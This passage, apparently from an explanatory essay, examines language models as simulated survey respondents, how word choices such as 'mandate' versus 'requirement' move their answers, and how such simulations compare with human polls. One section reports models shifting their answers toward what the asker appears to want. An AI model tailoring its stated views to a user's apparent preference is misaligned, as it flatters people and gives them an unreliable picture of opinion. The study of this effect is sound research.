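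Even careful grammatical rewrites can alter the content slightly. For example, "It is the vaccination certificate that organizers should be able to request" suggests a contrast with something else, such as a negative test, that the original does not.

Huang and colleagues also looked for the shift inside the models. A language model processes text in layers, each of which passes numbers called activations to the next. The researchers replaced the rewritten statement's activations at the last position in the prompt, just before the answer, with those from the original statement, and checked whether the original rating returned. Replacing the full output of middle and late layers restored the rating best, while replacing only one component of a layer restored it much less.

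This shows where the model carries the shift, but not where the shift begins. Late layers are bound to do well in such a test, because the last layer's output at the last position determines the answer. The pattern was similar for all the rewrites, whether they kept the meaning or reversed it. A loaded word could therefore affect the answer for different reasons and still produce the same pattern, so the method can't yet explain why a word matters. A minimal pair might allow a sharper test, since the tester could replace the activations at the tested word.

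In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models on questions with correct answers, using the original wording, synonyms and rearranged grammar. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge, synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.7 percentage points on average, and grammar changes lowered it by 1.6. The researchers conclude that models rely more on particular words than on sentence structure.

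The MMLU figure probably overstates the effect of pure synonyms. The program that replaced the words also changed the answer options, and in one question it turned "Hierarchy of needs", the name of psychologist Abraham Maslow's theory, into "Ladder of necessities". A well-informed person might hesitate over that too. In a reading test where the program had to leave the answer untouched, synonyms lowered scores by 3.4 points and grammar changes by 2.7, a much smaller difference than on MMLU. On opinion questions, Rupprecht and colleagues found that rephrasing a whole question usually changed answers more than replacing five words did.

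Larger models lost more accuracy on MMLU, perhaps because they started further above chance. Llama 3.2 1B started at 26%, about what guessing among four options would score, and dropped 0.9 points, while GPT-5 mini started at 80% and dropped 9.3. These drops don't show how either model's opinions would move, because a wrong answer on a knowledge test has no political direction.

### Four explanations for a word's effect

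If the hospital grid shows that "mandate" lowers support, there are at least four possible explanations, and each implies a different result when the tester changes the prompt or the model.

| Explanation | Why "mandate" would lower support | Result that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Different content | The model takes it to mean a stricter rule | The gap closes when both versions spell out the same rule |
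| One-sided text | In the training text, the word often appeared near opposition to such rules | The gap already exists in the base model and remains when the prompt states the asker's view |
| The asker's wishes | The word suggests that the asker dislikes the rule | The gap shrinks when the prompt states the asker's view |
| Persona stereotype | The word turns a simulated partisan into a caricature | The gap is larger with partisan personas than without personas, and larger than among real partisans |

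**Different content** is the easiest explanation to believe, because so many of the tested swaps changed the content, including "unprovoked invasion", Maslow's theory and several of the "forbid" questions. The tags "maybe?" and "right?" offer a rough test. "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" can mean that Luna might be better, which a model could accept for either option. "I should go with Luna, maybe?" leaves less room for that reading, and with that wording "maybe?" led "right?" by 21 points instead of 27. Content may therefore explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it. The direct test for a political term would be to add a full description of the policy to both versions, which none of these experiments did.

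**One-sided text.** This explanation predicts the consistent direction of the term effects, and *Framing the Narrative* suggests it as a possible cause. But the study didn't test it, and the other explanations predict the same direction. Results from base models would help separate the explanations, but the three Llama 2 base models are poor evidence because they probably tend to choose option A.

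Parikh had better material, from four open projects that publish their models at successive stages of training. No base model showed a clear difference between "right?" and "maybe?", while every finished model did, by 10 to 28 points. So later training produced that effect, at least in those four projects. A partisan noun could shift a base model's answers even though "right?" did not, because the text a base model learns from is full of political argument but has no assistant trying to please a user.

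Models respond to what the asker seems to want. When the prompt said "I've settled on Luna" before the neutral question, agreement rose by 24 points on average, with increases in 105 of the 106 models. Describing the user as liberal or conservative changed answers to political questions in every model with enough data, and changed them far more than describing the user's race, gender, age or education did.

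Revealing the asker's wishes may not explain how a loaded word changes answers. "Right?" and "I've settled on Luna" both show that the asker prefers Luna, yet many recent models agreed less after the first and more after the second. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the effects were −28 and +48 points. "Correct?" had nearly the same effect as "right?" from model to model, so the models seem to react to this form of request as well as the preference behind it.

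The term effects also raise doubt about whether partisan words work mainly by revealing the user's politics. If they did, the models that adapt most to a stated ideology should also react most to the words. Qwen 3.6 27B had the largest ideology gap of the eight models with data but the second-smallest multiple-choice term effect. Command A adapted less to ideology than any other open model but had more than twice Qwen's term effect. Across all eight, the correlation is only about 0.2, though eight models are too few to settle the question.

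To test this explanation on the hospital question, the tester can add a sentence such as "The person asking supports this rule" to both versions, then run the grid again with "opposes" in place of "supports". If "mandate" changes answers because it suggests the asker's view, the gap between the two versions should shrink once the prompt includes that view. If the effect comes from the word's associations in the training text, the gap should stay about the same.

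**Persona stereotype.** None of these experiments swapped a loaded word while the model was answering as different personas, so they provide no direct evidence for or against the persona-stereotype explanation. *Framing the Narrative* gave the model political descriptions of the user but never combined them with the contested terms. Its results do show that a single label such as "conservative" can outweigh everything else in a short biography, so a model could plausibly exaggerate a persona's stereotype.

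The hospital test could provide some evidence without extra work. The written prediction was that the gap would be larger for moderate personas than for strong partisans, whereas a stereotype effect would produce a larger gap for strong partisans. Showing that the model exaggerates would also require the missing split-ballot experiment on people.

More than one explanation may be true, and the explanation may differ between words. Current evidence most strongly supports the view that changes to a question's content and the asker's apparent wishes can both move a model's answers. How much either contributes to the effect of a single political noun is still unknown.

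### "Mandate" and "requirement" in a model

None of these experiments reports a result for "mandate" against "requirement". *Framing the Narrative* covers healthcare, and its full list of terms, which is not yet public, may include this pair. The size and direction of any effect on a model's answers remain unmeasured.

Swapping "mandate" for "requirement" may have a smaller effect than the average for contested terms, because most of those pairs set one side's preferred term against the other's, whereas supporters and opponents of vaccination rules used "mandate" about equally in 2021. The two words are also closer in meaning than "the Ukrainian government" and "the Kiev regime". The swap could still have a large effect in DeepSeek and almost none in Gemini. It makes sense to use enough frames to detect a gap of two or three points, and to run the grid separately on every model whose answers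 someone intends to use.

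## Deciding how far to trust a simulated opinion

If the hospital grid shows a model four points more favourable to a "requirement" than to a "mandate", the tester has learned something about the model. Whether the result also helps the tester understand people depends on how people react to the same two words. The change of word may shift people's answers, the model's, both or neither. The table shows which uses of the simulation are still justified in each case.

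| | Estimating support | Pretesting wording | Comparing groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and model both shift | Needs a check against human answers | Works for the direction, less well for the size | Works only if the word moves each simulated group as it moves the real one |
| Only people shift | Can be right for one wording at most | Fails, because it misses a real effect | Possible if the word moves all real groups equally |
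| Only the model shifts | Can be right for one wording at most | Fails, because it raises a false alarm | Possible if the word moves all simulated groups equally |
| Neither shifts | Needs a check against human answers | Works for this pair of words | Needs a check against human answers |

No published experiment has tested the swap between "mandate" and "requirement" on people, so nobody can say which row applies to it. A tester can still use the table to see what to check before using the numbers. "Neither shifts" should mean that the tester has ruled out any effect large enough to matter, and a nonsignificant result alone is not enough to do that.

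### The four cases

Pretesting with a model is most promising when the wording shifts both people's answers and the model's. A pollster mainly needs to know that two words draw different answers and which one draws more support, and simulations are fairly good at showing that. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* cites work in which GPT-4 simulated 70 survey experiments with 476 measured effects. The simulated effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85 but were too large on average. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, turned each human observation from a well-known survey experiment into a prompt and ran the same analysis on the human and model answers. The models reproduced the direction of several effects, but the size varied from model to model. A simulated gap is therefore a good reason to run a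 split-ballot experiment, but it doesn't reliably predict how large the gap will be among people.

A matching gap also doesn't show that the model estimates the level of support correctly. If people's support rose from 60% to 65% and the model's from 40% to 45%, the model would reproduce the effect of the wording but underestimate support by 20 points.

A simulation can match the overall effect of a wording change but get the differences between groups wrong. Suppose "requirement" raises real support by five points among both Republicans and Democrats, but in the simulation it raises support by ten points among Republicans and not at all among Democrats. If there are equal numbers of each, the overall effect is five points in both cases. This kind of error seems to be common. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) cites a comparison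 across 156 psychology and management experiments, in which models reproduced overall effects more reliably than effects that depend on a second factor.

When a wording change shifts people's answers but not the model's, pretesting fails outright, because the simulation makes two words look interchangeable when they aren't. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) gives an example from a set of 30 reworded moral scenarios. In the original, a person always pays off their debts before buying things for themselves. In the new version, they pay off their debts before buying food for their children. People's average rating fell from 2.56 to −0.32, while GPT-4o-mini's barely moved, from 3.70 to 3.81. This rewording changed the meaning, not the tone, so a model could fail here and still react to a loaded word. But a model that barely responds to this change may also fail to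 respond to subtler ones.

A tester can check whether a model misses wording effects by using a pair of terms whose effect on people is known, such as "welfare" and "assistance to the poor". A model that answers both versions alike is missing one of the largest wording effects on record. Reproducing the effect is weaker evidence for the model than missing it is against, because the training data probably included descriptions of that experiment.

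When a wording change shifts the model's answers but not people's, a pollster may drop a good word, and the estimate of support will depend on a choice that real respondents wouldn't have noticed. A comparison between groups can still hold, because subtracting one group's score from another's cancels any shift they share. *Probable but Not Valid* cites earlier work in which models reacted to wording changes that did not affect people. Establishing that a change doesn't affect people requires testing it on them, though, since even a typo had an effect on people in the Bamberg labelling experiment.

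If neither shifts, the pretest was right about this pair of words. But a model that answers "Support" to everything would pass too, so the tester also needs a pair that does change the model's answers.

### Whether sensitivity to wording is a fault

The best defence of a model that is sensitive to wording is that people are too. A silicon sample is supposed to behave like a survey sample, and survey respondents react strongly to words like "welfare". If a model gave the same answers whatever the question called the policy, it would imitate the public less accurately because it would be more consistent than the public is.

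But that only excuses the shifts that people also make. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) compared six models with 391 people in Britain who read Reddit comments on three topics and then updated their opinions. All six models changed their stance more often than the people did, but by smaller amounts, and none could rank the comments by how convincing people found them. The comments were arguments, not rewordings, so this isn't direct evidence about "mandate". It does show that a model's opinions can shift about as much as people's overall and still shift when people's would not.

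Survey researchers treat wording effects as a problem with questionnaires, and a simulation that perfectly copied people's sensitivity to wording would have the same problem. It would produce one level of support for a "mandate" and another for a "requirement", and the user would still have to decide which question to ask.

The defence that people are inconsistent too doesn't help someone evaluating a chatbot's own view of vaccination rules, because there is no population for the answer to resemble. If the model favours a rule under one name and rejects the same rule under another, its stated view is worth little.

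When a model is used as a silicon sample, simulating survey respondents, its answers should shift with wording as much as people's do, and shifting too little is an error just as shifting too much is. When the aim is to measure the model's default view, any shift caused by wording is an error unless the new word describes a different policy.

### Stable answers that are wrong

Repeating a question tests a model's consistency but not its accuracy. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, give an example about vaccines. They asked three models to predict how 340 people had answered the 2022 General Social Survey, based on each person's age, sex, education, income, religion and party. Each model made every prediction ten times, and the researchers kept its most common answer.

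Claude Sonnet 4.6 simulated public opinion very inaccurately, even though its answers were almost perfectly consistent between runs. On the question of whether vaccines are safe, it scored 0.97 for consistency, where 1 means complete agreement between runs.

| Vaccines are safe | People | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree or strongly agree | 70% | 61% | 100% |
| Neither | 26% | 5% | 0% |
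| Disagree or strongly disagree | 4% | 34% | 0% |

Claude predicted more than eight times as much disagreement as there was, while GPT-5.4-mini predicted none. Anyone who used only one of these models would have reported either a large sceptical minority or a unanimous public. Claude's errors were also larger for Republicans (1.62 steps on the five-point scale) than for Democrats (0.60). That difference would distort any comparison of the two parties, and repeating the simulation would not reveal it.

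The missing middle appears in other studies. In *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, Morris (2025) gave OpenAI models the personas of 1,500 Americans who had just taken a real survey. One question was about limiting local zoning rules so that developers could build more homes, a proposal too new for the models to have learned about in training. Of the real respondents, 28% wanted to limit the rules, 43% wanted to keep them and 29% didn't know. The simulated figures were 59%, 41% and 0%.

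The lack of "don't know" answers doesn't explain the reversal. Among people who gave an opinion, 39% wanted to limit the rules, still 20 points below the simulation. Vaccination rules are a far more familiar topic, so errors there may be smaller, but a similar reversal could happen with a new vaccine or an unusual exemption.

The simulation did better on well-known questions. The best of Morris's models missed Donald Trump's approval rating by an average of four points per answer option, and by eight points within groups defined by race or age. Another report from the same firm, Verasight, describes a system that came within about two points on two heavily polled questions but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent ones. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it benefits commercially if simulated ones fail, but academic studies have reached similar conclusions.

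### What validity studies have found

How good a simulated sample looks depends heavily on what the researcher compares, and averages are the easiest test to pass. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo take on the personas of 7,530 real respondents to an American election survey and rate 11 social and political groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Every simulated average fell within one standard deviation of the human average, and the averages put the groups in roughly the right order.

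The simulated data were unreliable in regressions, which social scientists use to estimate how far ratings depend on characteristics such as age, income and party. In 48% of cases the estimate from the simulated data differed significantly from the human one, and in 32% of those it had the opposite sign. The simulated answers also varied too little, so a researcher using them to plan a study of hostility between the parties would have concluded that 16 people were enough, when the human data showed that 129 were needed. Simulated answers are therefore unsuitable for deciding how many people a split-ballot experiment on "mandate" needs.

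ChatGPT 3.5 is obsolete, but later research finds similar problems. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitude questions. They measured how well a person's answer to one question predicts their other answers. On every measure, simulated people were more predictable than real ones. Controlling for the traits in the persona removed much more of this predictability in models than in people, so the models seem to derive opinions largely from those traits. Real people more often hold views that don't fit their profile, as when a conservative favours strict vaccination rules.

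#### Matching the answers but not the respondents

Kumagae and Kaneko went further and compared respondents' full sets of answers. They had six models answer 100 questions each from two American surveys, then looked for the simulated respondent most similar to each real person. They calculated a score by taking the distance within which 95% of the real people had a simulated match and dividing it by the corresponding distance between real people and their nearest real neighbours. A score of 1 means the simulated sample resembles the public as closely as another human sample would.

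| | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Another human sample | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Statistical model that links pairs of answers | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Each answer drawn separately from the human totals | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |

All six models did worse than a method that draws each answer at random from the human totals, which could easily describe the same person as both devout and an atheist. The researchers had fitted that method to the same human answers, which gave it an advantage. To give the models a similar advantage, they adjusted the models' answers until the total for every question matched the human total. The models then did better than the random draws, but still worse than the statistical model that links pairs of answers.

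For the hospital question, this matters more to someone who wants to know whose answers change with the wording than to someone who wants a single percentage. A silicon sample could produce the right totals for "mandate" and "requirement" even if the simulated respondents who switch hold combinations of views that hardly any real people hold.

#### Better predictions of individuals, worse totals

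Predicting individuals accurately can conflict with getting the group's total right. Suppose 60% of a group support a rule and nothing in their personas distinguishes supporters from the rest. A model that predicts "Support" for everyone is correct for 60% of individuals but puts total support at 100%. A model that answers "Support" at random 60% of the time gets the total right but is correct for only 52% of individuals.

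Huang and Lee found that a formal version of their prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's agreement with individual respondents about federal oversight of vaccine safety, but moved its overall distribution of answers further from the human one. The formal version listed the persona as labelled fields and described the respondent in the third person. With GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, the same change brought the distributions closer to the human one.

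The effects on Claude were small, at 0.046 on the agreement scale and 0.036 of a step on a three-point answer scale. Agreement rose because the predictions were more spread out, not because the errors were smaller. Anyone who had chosen the prompt by its agreement score would have made the estimate of public opinion slightly worse without knowing it.

Huang and Lee also compared the language models with an ordinary statistical model that used the same six facts about each person. Under the basic prompt, the language models matched individuals' answers less well than the statistical model in four of six comparisons, and were not clearly better in the other two. *When Synthetic Users Fail* recommends this kind of baseline for every such study, because a similarity score alone can look reassuring even when the simulation is poor.

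#### Checks that need little human data

In *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026) propose two checks that a tester can run before paying for a large survey. They tried the checks on nine models, which rated how harmful various claims would be to particular groups, and no model passed both.

One check is for logical consistency. If simulated women rate a claim 4 out of 6 and simulated men rate it 2, the simulated average person's rating should fall between the two. The researchers tested 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt. By their statistical test, the average fell where it should for at least 80% of the claims in only 12 combinations. The check is harder to pass when simulated men and women nearly agree, because a small random difference can then put the average outside the gap. But a simulated public that is more extreme than all of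 its parts clearly doesn't represent a real one.

The other check uses cases where the right pattern is obvious. Men and women should agree that a statement like "A circle is round" is harmless, and should differ somewhat on claims about abortion. GPT-4 showed no gender difference on either, while all three versions of GPT-3.5 showed one on both, including a gap of up to 0.72 points on the harmless statements.

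Both checks also apply to the hospital test. The word effect for a mixed sample should lie between the smallest and largest effects among its Democrats, Independents and Republicans. A question that no party disputes, such as whether hospital staff should wash their hands, shouldn't produce a partisan gap under any wording.

#### A result in favour of pretesting

The strongest evidence for a practical use comes from *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (Bafna, MacComas and colleagues, November 2026), which ruled out memorised answers. The researchers built 1,271 simulated respondents from people who had taken the 2025 Baltimore Area Survey, using their profiles and answers to 258 questions. GPT-4.1 then answered 22 questions that were new in 2026. The researchers registered its predictions on 8 July, before the survey went out, and later compared them with 1,161 residents'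 answers.

The table shows how well the simulation ranked the 22 questions. The last column shows how well the ranking from one half of the real respondents predicted the ranking from the other half, which is roughly the best result possible.

| Ranking of questions by | Simulation and people | Two halves of the people |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Variation in answers | 0.31 | 0.92 |
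| Gap between city and county | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Gap between Black and White residents | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Gap between full-time workers and the unemployed | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Gap between conservatives and liberals | 0.08 | 0.35 |

A researcher choosing between draft questions could have learned a good deal from the simulated responses, especially about differences between city and county. The failure on ideology is less serious than it looks, because conservatives and liberals hardly differed on these mostly local questions and even the two halves of the human sample disagreed about the ranking. The failure on variation is more serious, because simulated respondents agreed with each other too much, which could hide the fact that a question divides opinion.

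The study doesn't show that simulations can be used to choose between two wordings of one question. The 22 questions covered subjects as different as walking and local businesses, so their averages were far apart and easier to rank. The median error was 6% of the scale, larger than the four-point gap in the hospital grid. An error that affects both wordings equally would cancel out, but the study had no pairs of wordings to test this.

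### Averaging over wordings

A common remedy for unstable answers is to ask the question in several ways, perhaps six to 20, and average the results. Some users also average over models and personas. Averaging works well against accidental variation. In the hospital grid, the eight "mandate" scores have a standard deviation of about 3.9 points. An average over six such wordings would typically differ by 1.6 points from the average over all similar wordings, and an average over 20 by 0.9. Adding personas to a single wording would not reduce this error, because they all respond to the same sentence.

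The average does nothing about an error that all the wordings share. It can be written as:

> average result = true support + error shared by every wording + average of the separate wording errors

Adding wordings shrinks only the last term. If real support for the hospital rule were 65%, the grid's 51% for "mandate" would be 14 points too low, and testing 100 more sentences containing "mandate" would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong figure. Close agreement among the results might even make that figure more convincing.

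Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, ran into both problems while building a benchmark from the World Values Survey. Google's PaLM, a 2022 model, responded differently to "How important is religion in your life?" and "How unimportant is religion in your life?" Johnson made the results more reliable by averaging over sets of paraphrases, but still needed a separate correction for bias linked to the answer options.

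The religion example also shows that an average depends on which wordings it includes. If "important" pulls answers one way and "unimportant" the other, a set with equal numbers of each may cancel the two effects, while a set with five of one and one of the other will mostly reflect the majority. There is no neutral list of all the ways to ask a question, so someone has to choose the wordings. For the hospital question, averaging over "mandate" and "requirement" assumes that the two words should count equally. Reporting the two scores separately is more informative.

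Averaging over models can give an accurate result even when individual models are wrong. In Huang and Lee's data on vaccine safety, GPT-5.4-mini was 0.67 steps too favourable, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 0.56 steps too sceptical and Gemini 3 Flash was almost right. The opposite errors happened to cancel, so the average error of the three is only 0.05 steps. But averaging did not remove an error the models shared, which was to underuse the neutral category. Together they placed 2% of respondents there, while 26% of people had put themselves in it.

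### Neutral rewording and human data

Another remedy is to remove the loaded language. Chapala and colleagues tried this on simulated respondents who gave too many socially approved answers. They cut evaluative words such as "good" and "bad", asked what "this respondent" would think, and where possible asked about a policy instead of a social group. Across three models, these changes generally brought the simulated answers closer to the human ones. Reversing the questions gave mixed results. Telling the model to be logical, or promising that nobody would judge its answers, mostly made the answers more uniform.

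This is encouraging, but most of the average improvements could be due to chance. The rewrite also changed several things at once, so the third-person phrasing may not be what helped. When Huang and Lee tested that phrasing by itself, it had no clear effect on agreement with individuals, and any clear effect it had on errors or the overall distribution was for the worse.

The comparison also has a problem, because people answered the original questions while the model answered the rewritten ones. If people would also have answered the neutral version differently, a closer match means that two errors happened to offset each other. A tester studying the word "mandate" can't use neutral rewording, because replacing "mandate" with "rule" might give a better estimate of support for the policy but would give no information about the word.

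Only human data can correct a shared error. One way to use it is to try several set-ups on half of a human sample, choose the best, and test it on the other half. How well this works depends a great deal on the size of the sample. In *The threat of analytic flexibility*, the best set-up for one half of a group of 85 people put the correlation between two psychological scales at 0.169, when the true figure was 0.165. In the other half, it gave −0.02, when the true figure was 0.357. With 500 people and a different task, the chosen set-up did nearly as well on the second half as on the first.

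The obvious next step for the hospital question is to run the missing split-ballot experiment. With support near 50%, the experiment would need about 1,600 people per wording for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gap. That is expensive, but simulations can help decide where to spend the money. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) treats simulated answers as evidence of uneven quality and assigns more human respondents to the questions where the model is less informative. A tester with ten candidate terms could likewise use the grid to pick the two or three most worth testing on people.

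Some pollsters also object to simulated respondents on principle. The Pew Research Center says that AI estimates tend to stereotype groups and understate disagreement, though they may improve in time. It adds that the purpose of polling is to ask real people what they think, which better predictions would not change.

### How to get the result you want

A person who can choose the wording after seeing the scores can often choose the conclusion. In the invented hospital grid, an opponent of the rule could publish row 5 with "mandate" and report that only 46% support it. A supporter could publish row 4 with "requirement" and report 62%. Both would be quoting real output from the same model, with the same personas, in response to a question that sounds fair.

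Averaging over several wordings doesn't prevent someone from steering the result. The four lowest "mandate" scores average 48% and the four highest average 54%, so even someone committed to using the word "mandate" and averaging four wordings can decide whether the simulated public is for or against. The four highest "requirement" scores average 59%. The order of facts in the persona and the choice of model provide further ways to steer the result.

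*The threat of analytic flexibility* estimated one correlation using 252 defensible combinations of model, temperature, persona detail and question layout. The human figure was 0.26, but the simulated figures ranged from −0.40 to 0.78, so a researcher could have reported a strong link, no link or a reversed one. One set-up with GPT-3.5 gave 0.24 at a temperature of 1, close to the human figure, but 0.00 at 0.5 and −0.18 at 1.5.

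The same paper then repeated a well-known part of *Out of One, Many*, in which simulated answers had reproduced the pattern of relationships in a real election survey. The original match was 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Across the 53 of 66 new set-ups that produced enough usable answers, the match ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. A researcher who tries a few prompts and keeps the one that looks sensible is selecting from a similar spread of results, even without intending to cheat.

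### What to disclose

Readers can't detect such choices from a single percentage. They need the items below, which the tester will already have after running the grid properly.

| Disclose | What readers can then check |
|---|---|
| Every wording, with its score | Whether a few sentences produced the result |
| The lowest and highest scores | How far ordinary rewording moves the answer |
| The word effect, with an interval based on the frames | Whether the word stands out from that variation |
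| The model version, settings and dates | Whether a repeat uses the same model |
| When the tester fixed the wordings, and any trial runs before that | Whether the results influenced the choice |
| The human comparison, or a statement that there is none | Whether the figures say anything about people |

The date of a run matters, even when two runs are only a few weeks apart. Bisbee and colleagues sent ChatGPT the same prompt in April and July 2023 and got clearly different answers after an update. When Huang and Lee repeated their basic prompt after one to two months, GPT-5.4-mini matched human opinion about vaccine safety more closely than before, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched it less closely.

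For the invented grid, a short disclosure could read:

> Each of 500 simulated respondents answered every wording. The model was [name and dated version], run with default settings on 3–5 November 2026. Two people wrote the eight frames and registered them on 1 November, before any calls to the model. Support ranged from 46% to 58% for a "mandate" and from 50% to 62% for a "requirement". On average, support was 4.0 points higher for "requirement" (95% interval 2.0 to 6.0). All 16 questions and their scores are in the appendix. No survey has compared these words on people, so these figures describe the model and do not estimate public support.

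The hardest thing to verify is that the predictions were registered before anyone saw the results. Bafna and colleagues could prove this because the human answers didn't exist when they filed their predictions. A test on a model alone has no such safeguard, since anyone can run the grid privately in an afternoon, keep the frames that worked and register them the next day. Having a second person write new frames and repeat the test protects better against this, and takes little work once the program exists.
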